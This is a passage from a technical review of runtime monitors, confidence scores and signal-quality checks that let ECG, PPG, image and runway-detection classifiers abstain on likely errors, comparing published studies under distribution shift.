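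These stable errors can be common. On the ECG fibrillation task, the classifier was right on 98.1% of the recordings where noise didn't change its answer and on 61.2% of the others. On the PPG fibrillation task, the figures were 78.5% and 56.0%, so more than a fifth of the accepted answers were wrong even though none of the noise tried had changed them. About 76% of the PPG recordings had no fibrillation, so always answering "no fibrillation" would have been right almost as often as the accepted answers were. The index also rejects many correct answers, since 61.2% of the answers it flagged on the ECG task were right.

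### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Another common approach is to flag out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is only a substitute for detecting errors. They define a predictor's scope as the set of inputs it gets right:

$$D_f=\{x : f(x)=\Omega(x)\},$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the true answer. Any other input is out of model scope. Two networks trained on the same images can have different scopes, because they make different mistakes.

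A check for unusual inputs may reject an input that the predictor would have handled correctly, which lowers coverage without preventing an error. It also misses any errors the predictor makes on inputs that closely resemble its training data.

Unusual inputs are also hard to define. Guérin and colleagues made the CIFAR-10 photographs progressively brighter, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. The images don't stop belonging to the original distribution at any obvious point. It is much clearer whether an answer is wrong, although checking requires the true answer. Model scope therefore defines what a check should aim for and how to evaluate it, but not how to build it.

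Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector to find out how much the difference matters. They paired each of three ordinary image test sets with nine kinds of unusual images. Some showed objects from unfamiliar classes, some were blurred, brightened or pixelated, and others had small changes designed to fool a network. The simulated detector used the known labels to reject every unusual image and accept every ordinary one. The researchers repeated the test with two network designs, giving 54 combinations.

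The perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most combinations, even with unfamiliar classes, where every answer on an unusual image is wrong by definition. With altered images, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

The share of missed errors depends heavily on how many inputs are unfamiliar. Suppose a network is wrong on 6% of familiar images and on every unfamiliar one. With 10,000 of each, a perfect detector of unfamiliar images catches 10,000 of the 10,600 errors, or 94%. With 10,000 familiar images and only 100 unfamiliar ones, it catches 100 of 700 errors, or 14%. A device that mostly receives familiar inputs could therefore miss far more of its errors than these tests suggest.

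Guérin and colleagues also ranked six published detectors by how well they caught unusual images and by how well they caught errors, and the two rankings differed. A detector called Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but didn't stand out at catching unusual images. It draws the smallest box that contains the internal values a network produced for its training images, and rejects any input whose values fall outside the box. When the researchers drew the boxes using only training images that the network had classified correctly, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of rejections that were errors barely changed.

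### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied this distinction to a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They trained it on synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. An answer counted as wrong if the network missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there. They compared three monitors:

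- The operating-conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the limits for a normal approach.
- The training-distribution monitor rejects an image if its brightness, saturation, entropy or number of edges is extreme compared with the training images.
- The model-behaviour monitor compares values from the network's last layer with those from correct detections in training, using boxes like those in Outside-the-Box.

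The first two are input-only checks, and the last is predictor-aware. The table shows the errors caught and the correct answers refused as shares of all test images. Coverage and selective risk can be calculated from the published figures.

| Monitors used | Errors caught | Correct answers refused | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.9% | 79.5% | 19.6% |
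| Training distribution | 4.1% | 15.0% | 80.9% | 19.9% |
| Model behaviour | 4.0% | 6.6% | 89.4% | 18.1% |
| Operating conditions and model behaviour | 7.4% | 20.3% | 72.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 59.2% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors together caught about half of the errors, but the monitors also refused 41% of the images. Refusing 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The selective risk, which is the error rate on the images that were not refused, fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

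The input-only monitors were barely better than chance. The predictor was wrong on about 22% of the images each one rejected, compared with 20% of all images. It was wrong on 38% of the images the model-behaviour monitor rejected. This supports using information about the predictor on ordinary images, although even the model-behaviour monitor caught only a fifth of the errors.

The results were different for damaged images. The researchers added brightness, fog, two kinds of blur or random noise to the test images, each at three levels. They left out the operating-conditions monitor because damaging an image doesn't change the aircraft's position. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The training-distribution monitor rejected all of them, while the model-behaviour monitor caught only 6% of the errors, perhaps because noise also distorts the internal values it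 uses. With other kinds of damage, it caught between 16% and 34% of the errors, roughly similar to the 20% it caught on ordinary images.

The training-distribution monitor often refused too many images. With the weakest noise, the network was right on 68% of the images, but the monitor refused nearly all of them. It also missed some serious damage. With medium frosted blur, it caught 16% of the errors, the same share as the model-behaviour monitor, and together they caught 29%. Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out clearly unusual images first and using the model-behaviour monitor on the rest. They also conclude that the monitors refuse too many good answers to be used in safety-critical systems.

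Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, built a different model-behaviour monitor for a network that locates the corners of a runway. They broke down the network's internal values into 512 recurring patterns, many of which respond to features such as runway edges and markings. A simple classifier that checked for only about 34 of these patterns could tell images with a runway from images without one, with an AUC of 0.96.

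Valentin and colleagues call an input out of model scope when the features the network relies on are missing, while Guérin and colleagues use the term for any input the network gets wrong. The test fits the narrower meaning. No predictor can locate the corners of a runway that isn't in the image, so the AUC doesn't show how well the monitor detects mistakes particular to this network. On images with a runway, the median error was 1.9 pixels but the mean was 4.4, because a minority of images had much larger errors. Those images would be a better test of the monitor.

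### When a separate rejector can beat confidence

All of these monitors use rules or methods that someone designed. A system can also learn a rejector directly, and Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, in *Learning with Rejection*, showed why this can work better than any threshold on the predictor's confidence. In their framework, a predictor $h$ gives one of two answers and a separate function $r$ decides whether to give it. A wrong answer costs 1, an abstention costs $c$ and a correct answer costs nothing:

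$$L(h,r,x,y)=\mathbf 1[h(x)\text{ is wrong and }r(x)>0]+c\,\mathbf 1[r(x)\le 0].$$

If the predictor can be any function, the best one gives the true probability of each answer, and the best rejector is a threshold on its confidence, as in Chow's rule. But real predictors come from a limited family, such as those with straight-line boundaries. The best predictor in that family may have high confidence on inputs it is likely to get wrong.

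Cortes and colleagues illustrate this with inputs on a line. The numbers here are added for clarity. Suppose $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 10. Above 6 the true answer is always "yes", between 2 and 6 it is always "no", and below 2 it is random. The predictor can choose only one cut-off, and its confidence is the distance from that cut-off. The best cut-off is 6, which gives the right answer everywhere above 2.

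The system should abstain on inputs below 2, but the predictor's confidence is higher there than anywhere else on the "no" side because those inputs are furthest from the cut-off at 6. A confidence threshold first rejects the inputs nearest the cut-off, and the predictor's answers for these are all correct. The threshold can't reject all the random inputs below 2 without rejecting everything else too.

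If the penalty for abstaining is 0.25, answering every input gives an average penalty of 0.10, because a fifth of the inputs are random and half of those answers are wrong. No combination of a cut-off and a confidence threshold does better. A separate rejector that abstains whenever $x$ is below 2 lowers the average penalty to 0.05. This rejector is no more complicated than the predictor, since it also uses a single cut-off.

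Cortes and colleagues tested the idea on seven small public datasets by training a predictor and a rejector together. With a penalty of 0.25 for abstaining, their method had a lower average penalty than a standard confidence-based method on six datasets, significantly so on five. On a dataset of skin colours, the average penalty fell from 0.158 to 0.043. On the seventh, a liver disease dataset, their method rejected 98% of the inputs, so its average penalty was 0.248, almost the same as the 0.25 for never answering.

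They also compared the methods at equal rejection rates. On the skin dataset, both rejected about 5% of the inputs, and the error on the rest was 3.0% for the new method and 13.5% for the confidence-based one. But some of these figures are hard to interpret. On a dataset of Australian credit applications, the error of the confidence-based method rose from 8.1% to 34.9% when its rejection rate went from about 14% to 17%. Raising the threshold on a fixed set of scores can't produce that many new errors, so something else must have changed. The example on the line proves that a separate rejector can be better. But joint training changes the predictor along with the rejector, as it does in SelectiveNet, so the experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from having a separate rejector.

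Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) extend the theory to more than two classes in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*. They also analyse a two-stage version that trains the predictor first and then fits a rejector to it, which suits a network that is impractical to retrain. They give an example where a linear rejector makes the best possible decisions, but linear scores with an extra class for abstention can't. In their experiments on three image datasets, the two-stage method consistently did better than methods that treat abstention as an extra class. The experiments don't settle whether a separate rejector beats a threshold on ordinary confidence.

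The argument is weaker for flexible predictors. For predictions of a quantity, *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (2023) shows that training the predictor without considering rejection is no disadvantage if its family of functions includes one that gives the best prediction for every input. A large neural network may come close to meeting this condition. But the system still needs another score to decide when to abstain, because the best estimate of a heart rate, for example, doesn't indicate how far off it is likely to be.

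### Uncertainty wrappers

A learned rejector may be hard for an engineer to inspect. An uncertainty wrapper is a more transparent predictor-aware check, which Kläs and Sembach introduced in 2019 with the example of traffic sign recognition. It treats the predictor as a closed box and divides its uncertainty into three parts:

- Model fit covers the errors that remain when the input is good and the conditions are those the designers planned for.
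- Input quality covers the extra errors from poor inputs, such as blurred images.
- Scope compliance covers the chance that someone is using the predictor outside its intended conditions.

Here, scope means the conditions that the designers intended, while Guérin and colleagues use the word for the inputs that the predictor gets right.

To estimate the first two parts, a designer chooses measurable factors that might affect the predictor, and a decision tree uses them to group inputs with similar error rates. For a heart rate monitor, one group might contain windows with little motion and a strong pulse. The designer then counts the predictor's errors in each group on held-out data. When a new window arrives, the wrapper finds its group and returns that group's error estimate.

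The wrapper can therefore use an ordinary signal quality index and learn how often this predictor is wrong in each range of values. If the predictor is accurate on weak pulses, a low perfusion index will hardly raise the estimated error. A designer who replaces the predictor can keep the same factors but has to count the new predictor's errors.

A separate part of the wrapper estimates how likely the system is to be within its intended conditions. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) gives the example of checking a vehicle's GPS position against the region for which engineers designed a traffic sign recogniser. The wrapper combines this estimate with the one from the tree. Suppose a group has an error rate of 5% and there is a 10% chance that the system is out of scope. If the designer cautiously counts every out-of-scope answer as unreliable,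 the chance of a reliable answer is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%.

The estimates need a lot of data, especially when errors are rare. If the predictor makes no errors on 40 held-out windows, the designer can be 95% confident only that its error rate in that group is below about 7%. Getting that limit down to 1% takes about 300 windows without an error. This matters for accurate predictors, such as the blood cell classifier to which *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) applies the method.

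A tree with more groups has fewer windows in each, but if there are few groups, windows with quite different risks may get the same estimate. The estimate can also jump when a factor crosses a boundary, even if the input has hardly changed. If the designer leaves out a factor that causes errors, the wrapper can't use it to separate good answers from bad ones.

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) extends the method to systems that combine several measurements from one source, as a heart rate monitor might combine successive windows of data. Repeated measurements help less if they share a cause of error. For example, ten windows recorded while a runner's band is loose may all give the same wrong heart rate.

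### When two checks miss the same errors

The same problem arises when a designer combines two checks. In the earlier example, the predictor made 120 errors on 1,000 windows. An imperfect input-only check removed 92 of them, leaving 28 errors in 740 answers, a selective risk of 3.8%. Suppose the designer adds a confidence check that catches half of the predictor's errors and, for simplicity, never rejects a correct answer.

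If the confidence check is just as good at catching the errors that the first check missed, it catches 14 of the remaining 28. The system then gives 726 answers with 14 errors, a selective risk of 1.9%. But the 60 errors it catches could all be among the 92 that the first check had already removed. In that case, all 28 errors remain and the second check adds nothing. At the other extreme, its 60 could include all 28, which would leave no errors. The number of remaining errors is

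$$120\times P(\text{first check misses})\times P(\text{second check misses}\mid\text{first check misses}).$$

The first probability is 28/120. The last one, the probability that the second check misses an error the first one missed, is 0.5 if the checks miss errors independently, 1 if the second check misses all of those errors, and 0 if it catches them all. Knowing what share of errors each check catches therefore isn't enough to predict what share they catch together.

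Of the 28 remaining errors, 18 are on clean windows and 10 on corrupted ones. If the confidence check catches half of the errors on clean windows but none on corrupted ones, 19 errors remain in 731 answers, a selective risk of 2.6%. This is lower than with the input-only check but higher than in the independent case.

In the runway study, the three monitors missed 77%, 80% and 80% of the errors when used separately. If they had missed errors independently, all three together would have missed about 49% of the errors, leaving undetected errors on 10.0% of all images. The actual figure was 10.5%, so their misses overlapped only slightly more than independent misses would, possibly because the monitors used different information. But this doesn't make them good monitors, because checks that reject inputs at random also miss errors independently.

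Checks that share inputs or training may overlap more. *CLSP-REQA* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) built a quality score into a network that predicts epileptic seizures from electrical signals measured on the scalp. Adding the score and a rule for using it raised the AUC from 0.709 to 0.743 on recordings from 23 patients, each assessed by a network trained without that patient's data. But the training had no examples of good and bad signals, and the loss function measured only the seizure prediction, so the score could have become a second version of that prediction.

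Chen and colleagues test this in three ways: they add artificial noise to see if the score falls, compare the score with a separate quality index, and measure how closely it follows the seizure probability. They report that the score carries information distinct from the prediction. A useful second check needs this property, but the property isn't sufficient, because a random number would also be distinct from the prediction. A more direct test would measure how many of the network's high-confidence errors the quality score catches.

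Their system's combined score can also hide an abstention. When quality is low, the system caps the score at 0.3 and raises a warning, but the accuracy tests count any score below 0.5 as a prediction that no seizure is coming. A noisy recording made just before a seizure would therefore count as a negative prediction, although the system had no reliable basis for one.

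## Which checks still work on new devices, patients and settings

A check generalizes if it still prevents errors on data from a device, group of people or setting that its designers didn't use when they built it. To do this, its score must still rank the inputs that the predictor gets right above those it gets wrong, and its threshold must still fall at a useful point in that ranking.

A quality check's threshold and its ranking of windows can each fail without the other failing. Suppose a company tunes a quality threshold on watch A so that the system answers 800 of every 1,000 windows, then uses the same threshold on two new models. On all three watches, the predictor would get 100 of every 1,000 windows wrong if it answered them all. Watch B has a brighter light, which raises every score but leaves the order unchanged. Watch C filters the signal differently, which scrambles the order.

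| | Answers given | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Selective risk after resetting coverage to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch A | 800 | 20 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Watch B | 980 | 85 | 8.7% | 2.5% |
| Watch C | 800 | 80 | 10% | 10% |

On watch B, most of the errors pass the threshold. An engineer can fix this by raising the threshold until the system answers 800 windows again, which requires recordings from the new watch but not the true heart rates. On watch C, the score no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, so no threshold helps. A company that monitored only coverage would miss this problem, though it would notice the one with watch B.

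If the predictor makes more errors on the new device, restoring the old coverage won't restore the old risk, so the engineer needs labelled data to choose a threshold. Haidamous and Hoog Antink acknowledge that even their perturbation-based index may need labelled data for this. They leave open whether a threshold chosen on one dataset works on another.

### Confidence scores under many kinds of shift

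Before 2022, researchers usually tested confidence scores against one kind of failure at a time. Those who studied misclassification used new images from the same source as the training data, and those who studied out-of-distribution detection used objects from classes the network had never seen. Few tested the cases in between, although one group had studied question answering on unfamiliar subjects. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, brought these lines of research together in a benchmark called FD-Shifts. Besides ordinary test images, it includes three kinds of shift:

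- Corruption covers 15 kinds of image damage, each at five strengths.
- Sub-class shift covers known classes that look different from the training examples, such as an unfamiliar breed of ape or tissue from a different hospital.
- New-class shift covers objects that belong to none of the classes the network knows.

Jaeger and colleagues compared 13 scores on six image datasets, using small convolutional networks and a larger pretrained vision transformer. They measured the area under the risk-coverage curve, the selective risk averaged over all coverage levels. This measure reflects both the predictor's accuracy and how well the score ranks its predictions, which matters because some methods change how the predictor trains and therefore which errors it makes.

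The table shows some results for a small network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. ConfidNet is an added network that estimates the probability the classifier gave to the true class. The maximum logit is the classifier's largest output before the softmax function. The new-class column uses a different mix of images, so its figures are comparable only with each other.

| | Ordinary images | Sub-class shift | Corruption | New classes |
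|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | 7.0% | 23.0% | 28.9% | 32.1% |
| Maximum class probability with Monte Carlo dropout | 6.7% | 21.7% | 26.9% | 31.8% |
| ConfidNet | 7.3% | 23.2% | 29.0% | 28.5% |
| Maximum logit | 8.8% | 23.3% | 31.2% | 27.0% |

No method from the literature beat the maximum class probability, with or without dropout, across the whole range of failures. For new classes, however, methods from out-of-distribution research often did better, especially when the new images came from an entirely different context. One of them, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far the network's internal values are from those of its training images. On the vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, it lowered the average risk from 25.5% to 22.2% for the same new classes but raised it from 7.0% to 15.8% under sub-class shift.

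The finding holds overall, but individual results vary a lot. On tissue from a new hospital, ConfidNet had a slightly lower average risk than the maximum class probability (13.2% against 14.3%). In the same test with the vision transformer, the plain version had an average risk of 6.3% and the dropout version 30.4%. A designer who concluded that any softmax score is safe could have chosen the one with almost five times the average risk.

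The benchmark also doesn't show how much a shift degrades the ranking. The average risk was four times as high on corrupted images as on ordinary ones, but it would have risen even with a perfect ranking, because the network made more mistakes on corrupted images.

A score averaged over all thresholds doesn't measure whether a particular threshold still works on new data. Jaeger and colleagues tested this for ConfidNet on CIFAR-100. They used a procedure by Geifman and El-Yaniv that picks the threshold with the highest coverage while keeping the chance of exceeding a target risk below a chosen limit. With a target risk of 15%, the thresholds worked on ordinary test images, but the risk began to exceed the target as the image damage grew stronger. The researchers call guarantees under unknown shifts an open problem.

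They also found that lower numerical precision can damage the ranking. When a network is very confident, the computer may round many different probabilities to exactly 1, which erases their order. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the average risk was about 0.1% with 64-bit numbers, 0.35% with 32-bit numbers and 0.76% with 16-bit numbers, while accuracy stayed the same. Moving a predictor to a small device with coarser arithmetic could therefore weaken its confidence score without changing its answers.

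### What researchers have found since

Later work mostly supports using simple scores. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that in careful evaluations, elaborate scores have rarely detected failures better than simple ones. It also cites a benchmark on medical images under distribution shift in which no single score was best across settings.

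New classes are still a problem for most confidence scores. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* mixed images from new classes with familiar ones and raised the confidence threshold step by step. For most scores, the selective risk stopped falling and, as coverage approached zero, jumped almost to the level of answering everything, so the answers with the highest confidence were among the least reliable. The risk kept falling for two scores based on margins between raw class scores and for one based on the nearest training examples.

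Scores that measure only how unusual an input is have also had mixed results. In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024), networks that outlined organs or tumours did worse on average on scans that differed from their training data, but they still handled some of those scans well and failed on several that resembled the training data.

*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested failure detectors on networks that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The performance of detectors that look for unfamiliar internal values varied widely across 12 groups of tasks, possibly because robots often succeed in unfamiliar scenes. A predictor-aware check that uses perturbations had the best average AUC, 0.87, compared with 0.81 for a method that samples several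 possible actions and measures how much they differ. However, the perturbation check can still be weak under a particular shift. In one group of tasks with moved objects, its AUC was only 0.64, while the sampling method's was 0.48, no better than chance.

### Blood pressure estimates on four outside datasets

Most of this evidence comes from photographs. Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift*, ran a similar test on pulse signals. They trained networks to estimate blood pressure from the PPG recordings of 1,158 surgical patients and tested them on 144 other patients from the same source. They then tested the same networks on four outside datasets:

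- BCG contains laboratory recordings of 40 mostly healthy people.
- Sensors contains intensive-care recordings of 1,195 people.
- UCI contains hospital recordings of 10,793 people.
- PPGBP contains recordings of 218 people with cardiovascular disease, each only 2.1 seconds long.

Some networks predicted a variance along with each estimate. The others gave only an estimate, so their uncertainty came entirely from the spread between dropout runs or between the five members of an ensemble. The table shows the average error for systolic pressure in mmHg. The dropout results are for networks with 40% of the units in each dropout layer switched off.

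| | Same source | BCG | Sensors | UCI | PPGBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, predicted variance | 12.8 | 13.6 | 18.7 | 19.8 | 19.3 |
| Dropout, predicted variance | 12.3 | 12.2 | 17.9 | 21.2 | 17.1 |
| Ensemble, predicted variance | 12.3 | 12.8 | 18.3 | 19.1 | 16.8 |
| Dropout, spread only | 12.4 | 10.6 | 17.8 | 22.4 | 17.9 |
| Ensemble, spread only | 12.2 | 13.4 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 17.1 |

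The methods were almost equally accurate on the original source, and all of them did much worse on three of the outside datasets. On BCG, the errors changed little and sometimes fell, so a new setting isn't always harder. The errors on the other three are very large for a medical measurement. If blood pressures in the Sensors data follow a bell curve, always guessing their average would be off by about 17.4 mmHg, roughly the same as the networks. Abstaining can't help much when few predictions are accurate.

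Moulaeifard and colleagues judged the intervals with the Winkler score. For an interval from $L$ to $U$ that should contain the true value $y$ with probability $1-\alpha$, it is

$$W=(U-L)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\;L-y,\;y-U).$$

The score increases with the interval's width and with how far it misses the true value, so lower is better. A 95% interval from 100 to 140 mmHg scores 40 if the true value is 130. If the true value is 145, the interval misses by 5 mmHg and scores 240. The next table shows the average score for intervals of about 95%, before and after conformal prediction adjusted them using 45 more patients from the original source.

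| | Same source | BCG | Sensors | UCI | PPGBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, predicted variance | 98 → 79 | 137 → 89 | 272 → 139 | 254 → 152 | 193 → 150 |
| Dropout, predicted variance | 79 → 76 | 87 → 72 | 169 → 143 | 208 → 174 | 166 → 139 |
| Ensemble, predicted variance | 89 → 76 | 92 → 78 | 165 → 128 | 173 → 136 | 131 → 110 |
| Dropout, spread only | 403 → 82 | 306 → 80 | 624 → 134 | 798 → 166 | 541 → 123 |
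| Ensemble, spread only | 329 → 96 | 279 → 123 | 412 → 143 | 444 → 156 | 126 → 576 |

Intervals based on spread alone were usually far too narrow. Adjusting them with conformal prediction helped in every case but one, even on data unlike that of the patients used to calibrate it. This fits the earlier study by Bench and colleagues, in which conformal prediction struggled on new patients mostly with 68% intervals. Even after the adjustment, scores on Sensors, UCI and PPGBP were much worse than on the original source.

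The exception shows how an adjustment can fail. On the original source, the members of the spread-only ensemble differed by only about 3 mmHg, much less than their typical error, so the adjustment multiplied the spread by a large factor. On PPGBP, the members already differed by about 25 mmHg, and applying the same factor produced intervals that, judging by the scores, were well over 500 mmHg wide. A device that abstained whenever an interval was wider than 60 mmHg would have abstained on almost every input.

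Uncertainty also tended to grow more slowly than error. The single network's average predicted standard deviation rose by 15% from the original source to PPGBP, while its error rose by 51%. The ensemble with predicted variances did better because its members disagreed more on unfamiliar data. On PPGBP, its total uncertainty rose by 46% and its error by 36%, but on UCI, its uncertainty rose by only 35% and its error by about 55%. A fixed uncertainty threshold would therefore probably let through more error on UCI than on the original source.

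These figures are averages for whole datasets. Moulaeifard and colleagues didn't test whether the uncertainty ranks individual recordings correctly within a dataset, or how much the error falls when a device rejects the least certain ones.

### Quality checks on new devices and recordings

An input-only check doesn't depend on the predictor's training data, but it still may not work in new conditions because its own rules come from particular data and hardware. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Self-Supervised and Topological Signal-Quality Assessment for Any PPG Device* that companies tune the quality thresholds in commercial wearables to the colour of the light and the way the sensor is mounted. A software update or a move to a different part of the body can make those thresholds wrong.

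Shao and colleagues propose an index meant to avoid this, which learns from 276 hours of unlabelled wrist recordings. It works in three steps:

1. A network learns to describe each eight-second window with 512 numbers. Training alters each window in two different ways, for example by adding noise, stretching it in time or blanking out a short piece, and rewards the network for giving both versions a similar description.
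2. A method from topology, the mathematics of shape, reduces the description to four numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm groups windows with similar numbers. The index labels the largest dense group clean and everything else poor.

Shao and colleagues evaluated the index mainly by how well separated the groups are. Its silhouette score was 0.72, on a scale from −1 to 1 where higher values mean tighter and more distinct groups. The score doesn't measure whether the groups correspond to good and bad signals, or whether rejecting one group would remove heart rate errors. They cite earlier studies in which discarding poor signals helped, but leave testing this with their own index to future work.

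They also compared the index with two existing template-matching scores, setting the thresholds so that all three methods accepted the same share of windows. The index agreed with one score on 82% of windows and with the other on 87%. The paper gives the accepted share as 24% in one place and implies 76% in others, but either way, two unrelated checks would agree on about 64% of windows. The agreement is therefore moderately above chance, but again it does not directly measure errors.

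The claim about "any device" is also largely untested. The recordings came from two datasets, both made at the wrist with green light and both used in training. A real test would leave one device out of training and test on it. The training method may also be a problem, because it rewards the network for ignoring noise and missing pieces, which a quality check should detect. Shao and colleagues also warn that calling the largest group clean could reverse the labels in very noisy data. During a long run, the largest group might be windows dominated by arm swing, and the index would then accept those and reject the good ones.

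In *Evaluating ECG Signal Quality Assessment Methods on Real-World Wearable Data*, Tabassum, Mummidi and colleagues tested four public methods on a standard set of 460 ECG segments with artificial noise and on 3,403 segments from a patch that people wore for 14 days. Two cardiology clinicians had labelled the patch segments as interpretable or not, and agreed closely (kappa of 0.88).

A neural network was the most accurate method on the artificial noise, at 88.5%, but its accuracy was only 75% on a version of the patch data with equal numbers of good and bad segments, where guessing would give 50%. That was a relative improvement of only 4% over a set of hand-written rules, which implies about 72% for the rules. The network took 5.5 seconds per segment, and the rules took about 6 milliseconds. A designer who had seen only the results on artificial noise would have expected much more from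 the network, though some of the drop may come from differences in how the two datasets define a bad segment.

Other trained checks have lost accuracy on new recordings. The small networks by Zhao, Kaisti and colleagues did much worse on intensive-care data. The two trained indices that Haidamous and Hoog Antink tested on a second dataset barely separated good answers from bad ones.

Formulas that need no training have a different weakness, which is that the relationship between an index and signal quality can depend on the sensor. For video, Nguyen and colleagues had to discard indices whose relationship with error changed direction from one person to another. They also cite a comparison by Elgendi and colleagues of eight indices on video signals, which found that the perfusion index was uninformative and that a signal-to-noise ratio and kurtosis were best. On finger recordings, Elgendi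 had found skewness the best.

Some evidence suggests that quality scores can carry over. *A Sliding Scale Signal Quality Metric of Photoplethysmography* describes two simple measures, one of which is how consistent a signal is with itself. Both were related to heart rate accuracy in existing recordings and in new ones, including some from a sensor worn on the chest. This supports the scores' ranking of signals, which is harder to repair than the threshold, but a designer would still need to check the threshold on each device.

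### Why the two kinds of evidence don't line up

Researchers usually score quality checks against human labels and confidence against the predictor's errors. *Real-Time Quality Index to Control Data Loss in Real-Life Cardiac Monitoring Applications* lists several quality indices that matched expert annotation 93% to 95% of the time. For confidence in pulse signal predictions, Harris and colleagues recommend comparing predicted variances with actual errors, or counting how often intervals contain the true value. These methods measure different things, so a 95% match with experts can't be compared with a 95% interval.

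When a model's uncertainty conflicts with a dataset's quality labels, it can be hard to tell which is wrong. *BayesBeat* (2020) describes a network that detects atrial fibrillation in PPG and uses its own uncertainty to filter out noisy signals. The uncertainty often disagreed with the dataset's quality labels, and the paper concludes from example traces that the labels were inconsistent and the uncertainty was right. That may be correct, but inspecting traces can't show whether filtering by uncertainty or by the labels would remove more wrong diagnoses.

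Studies that do report errors often differ in how much data they drop. *SiamQuality* compares heart rate errors across several studies but warns that the figures aren't comparable, because some studies removed poor signals before testing and others kept everything. The same problem affects automated defibrillators, which decide whether a heart rhythm needs a shock. Lim, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel*, note that one commercial system gives no decision in about 30% of analyses, and its published accuracy covers only the rest. Another pauses chest compressions to check again in 27.7% of analyses.

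Lim and colleagues include undecided cases in their results. Their system uses a second network to check the first network's decision, and gives no decision if the two disagree. They trained it on public ECG databases and tested it on a defibrillator manufacturer's recordings of 464 people, to which they added interference from chest compressions. When the interference was as strong as the heart signal, the system left 1.1% to 1.5% of segments undecided and met those of the American Heart Association's accuracy criteria that the test could assess. When the interference had twice the power of the heart signal, the system no longer met them. This is good evidence that a check based on the predictors' own behaviour can work on new patients if interference isn't too strong, but the study doesn't compare it with a signal quality index.

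A fair comparison would run one predictor on recordings from a new device, use each check to reject the same share of them, and count the errors in the rest. Repeating this at many rejection rates would be better. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (2023) recommends comparing methods over a range of thresholds, because the right balance between coverage (the share of recordings kept) and accuracy is rarely known in advance.

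### The closest direct comparison

No study appears to have compared a separate quality check with a predictor's confidence on the same shifted data at equal coverage. Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints*. They used 21,799 ten-second ECGs from 18,869 patients and a network that recognises groups of heart disease. In each of four tests, they removed one group of diseases from the training data so that it appeared only in testing. They also added noise from moving electrodes to about 16.5% of the test recordings.

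Their input-only check is a small network that learns to place acceptable ECGs, whether healthy or showing a known disease, close to a fixed point. The further a new recording lands from that point, the more likely the check is to reject it. They measured confidence by the disagreement between repeated runs with Monte Carlo dropout or between members of a deep ensemble.

The filter detected some unfamiliar diseases better than the confidence methods did, but not all. For thickened heart muscle and conduction disorders, the filter had an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78, against 0.68 to 0.69 for the confidence methods. For heart attacks and changes in the ST and T parts of the heartbeat, the confidence methods did better, with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.74 against 0.66 to 0.67 for the filter.

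The researchers then tested the complete systems. They counted a decision as correct if the system rejected a recording with noise or an unfamiliar disease, or if it accepted any other recording and got all four disease labels right. The table shows each system's highest share of correct decisions, with the share of recordings it rejected in brackets.

| Disease missing from training | Separate filter | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
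|---|---|---|---|
| Thickened heart muscle | 65.0% (22%) | 60.1% (28.5%) | 63.0% (26.5%) |
| Conduction disorders | 65.1% (28%) | 60.9% (35%) | 63.3% (37%) |
| ST and T changes | 61.6% (29.5%) | 62.8% (42.5%) | 62.4% (41.5%) |
| Heart attack | 62.6% (35%) | 62.5% (47.5%) | 61.6% (40%) |

The filter matched or beat confidence in three of the four tests, while rejecting fewer recordings. It also used less energy, because it can reject a recording before the classifier runs. If the filter uses energy $E_f$, one run of the classifier uses $E_c$, and the filter rejects a share $r$ of recordings, the average energy per recording is $E_f+(1-r)E_c$. A method that needs $K$ runs of the classifier uses $KE_c$ whether or not it rejects the recording. On the processor tested, the filter system used 1.9 to 7.0 millijoules per recording, compared with 8.8 to 17.5 for the ensembles and 52.5 for dropout.

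But the scoring favours the filter, because it mostly measures whether a system can recognise unsuitable inputs rather than whether it can avoid wrong answers. Rejecting a clean recording of a familiar disease counts as a mistake even when the classifier would have got it wrong, so confidence gets no credit for its main advantage, catching errors on ordinary inputs. Accepting a noisy recording also counts as a mistake, even if the diagnosis is right.

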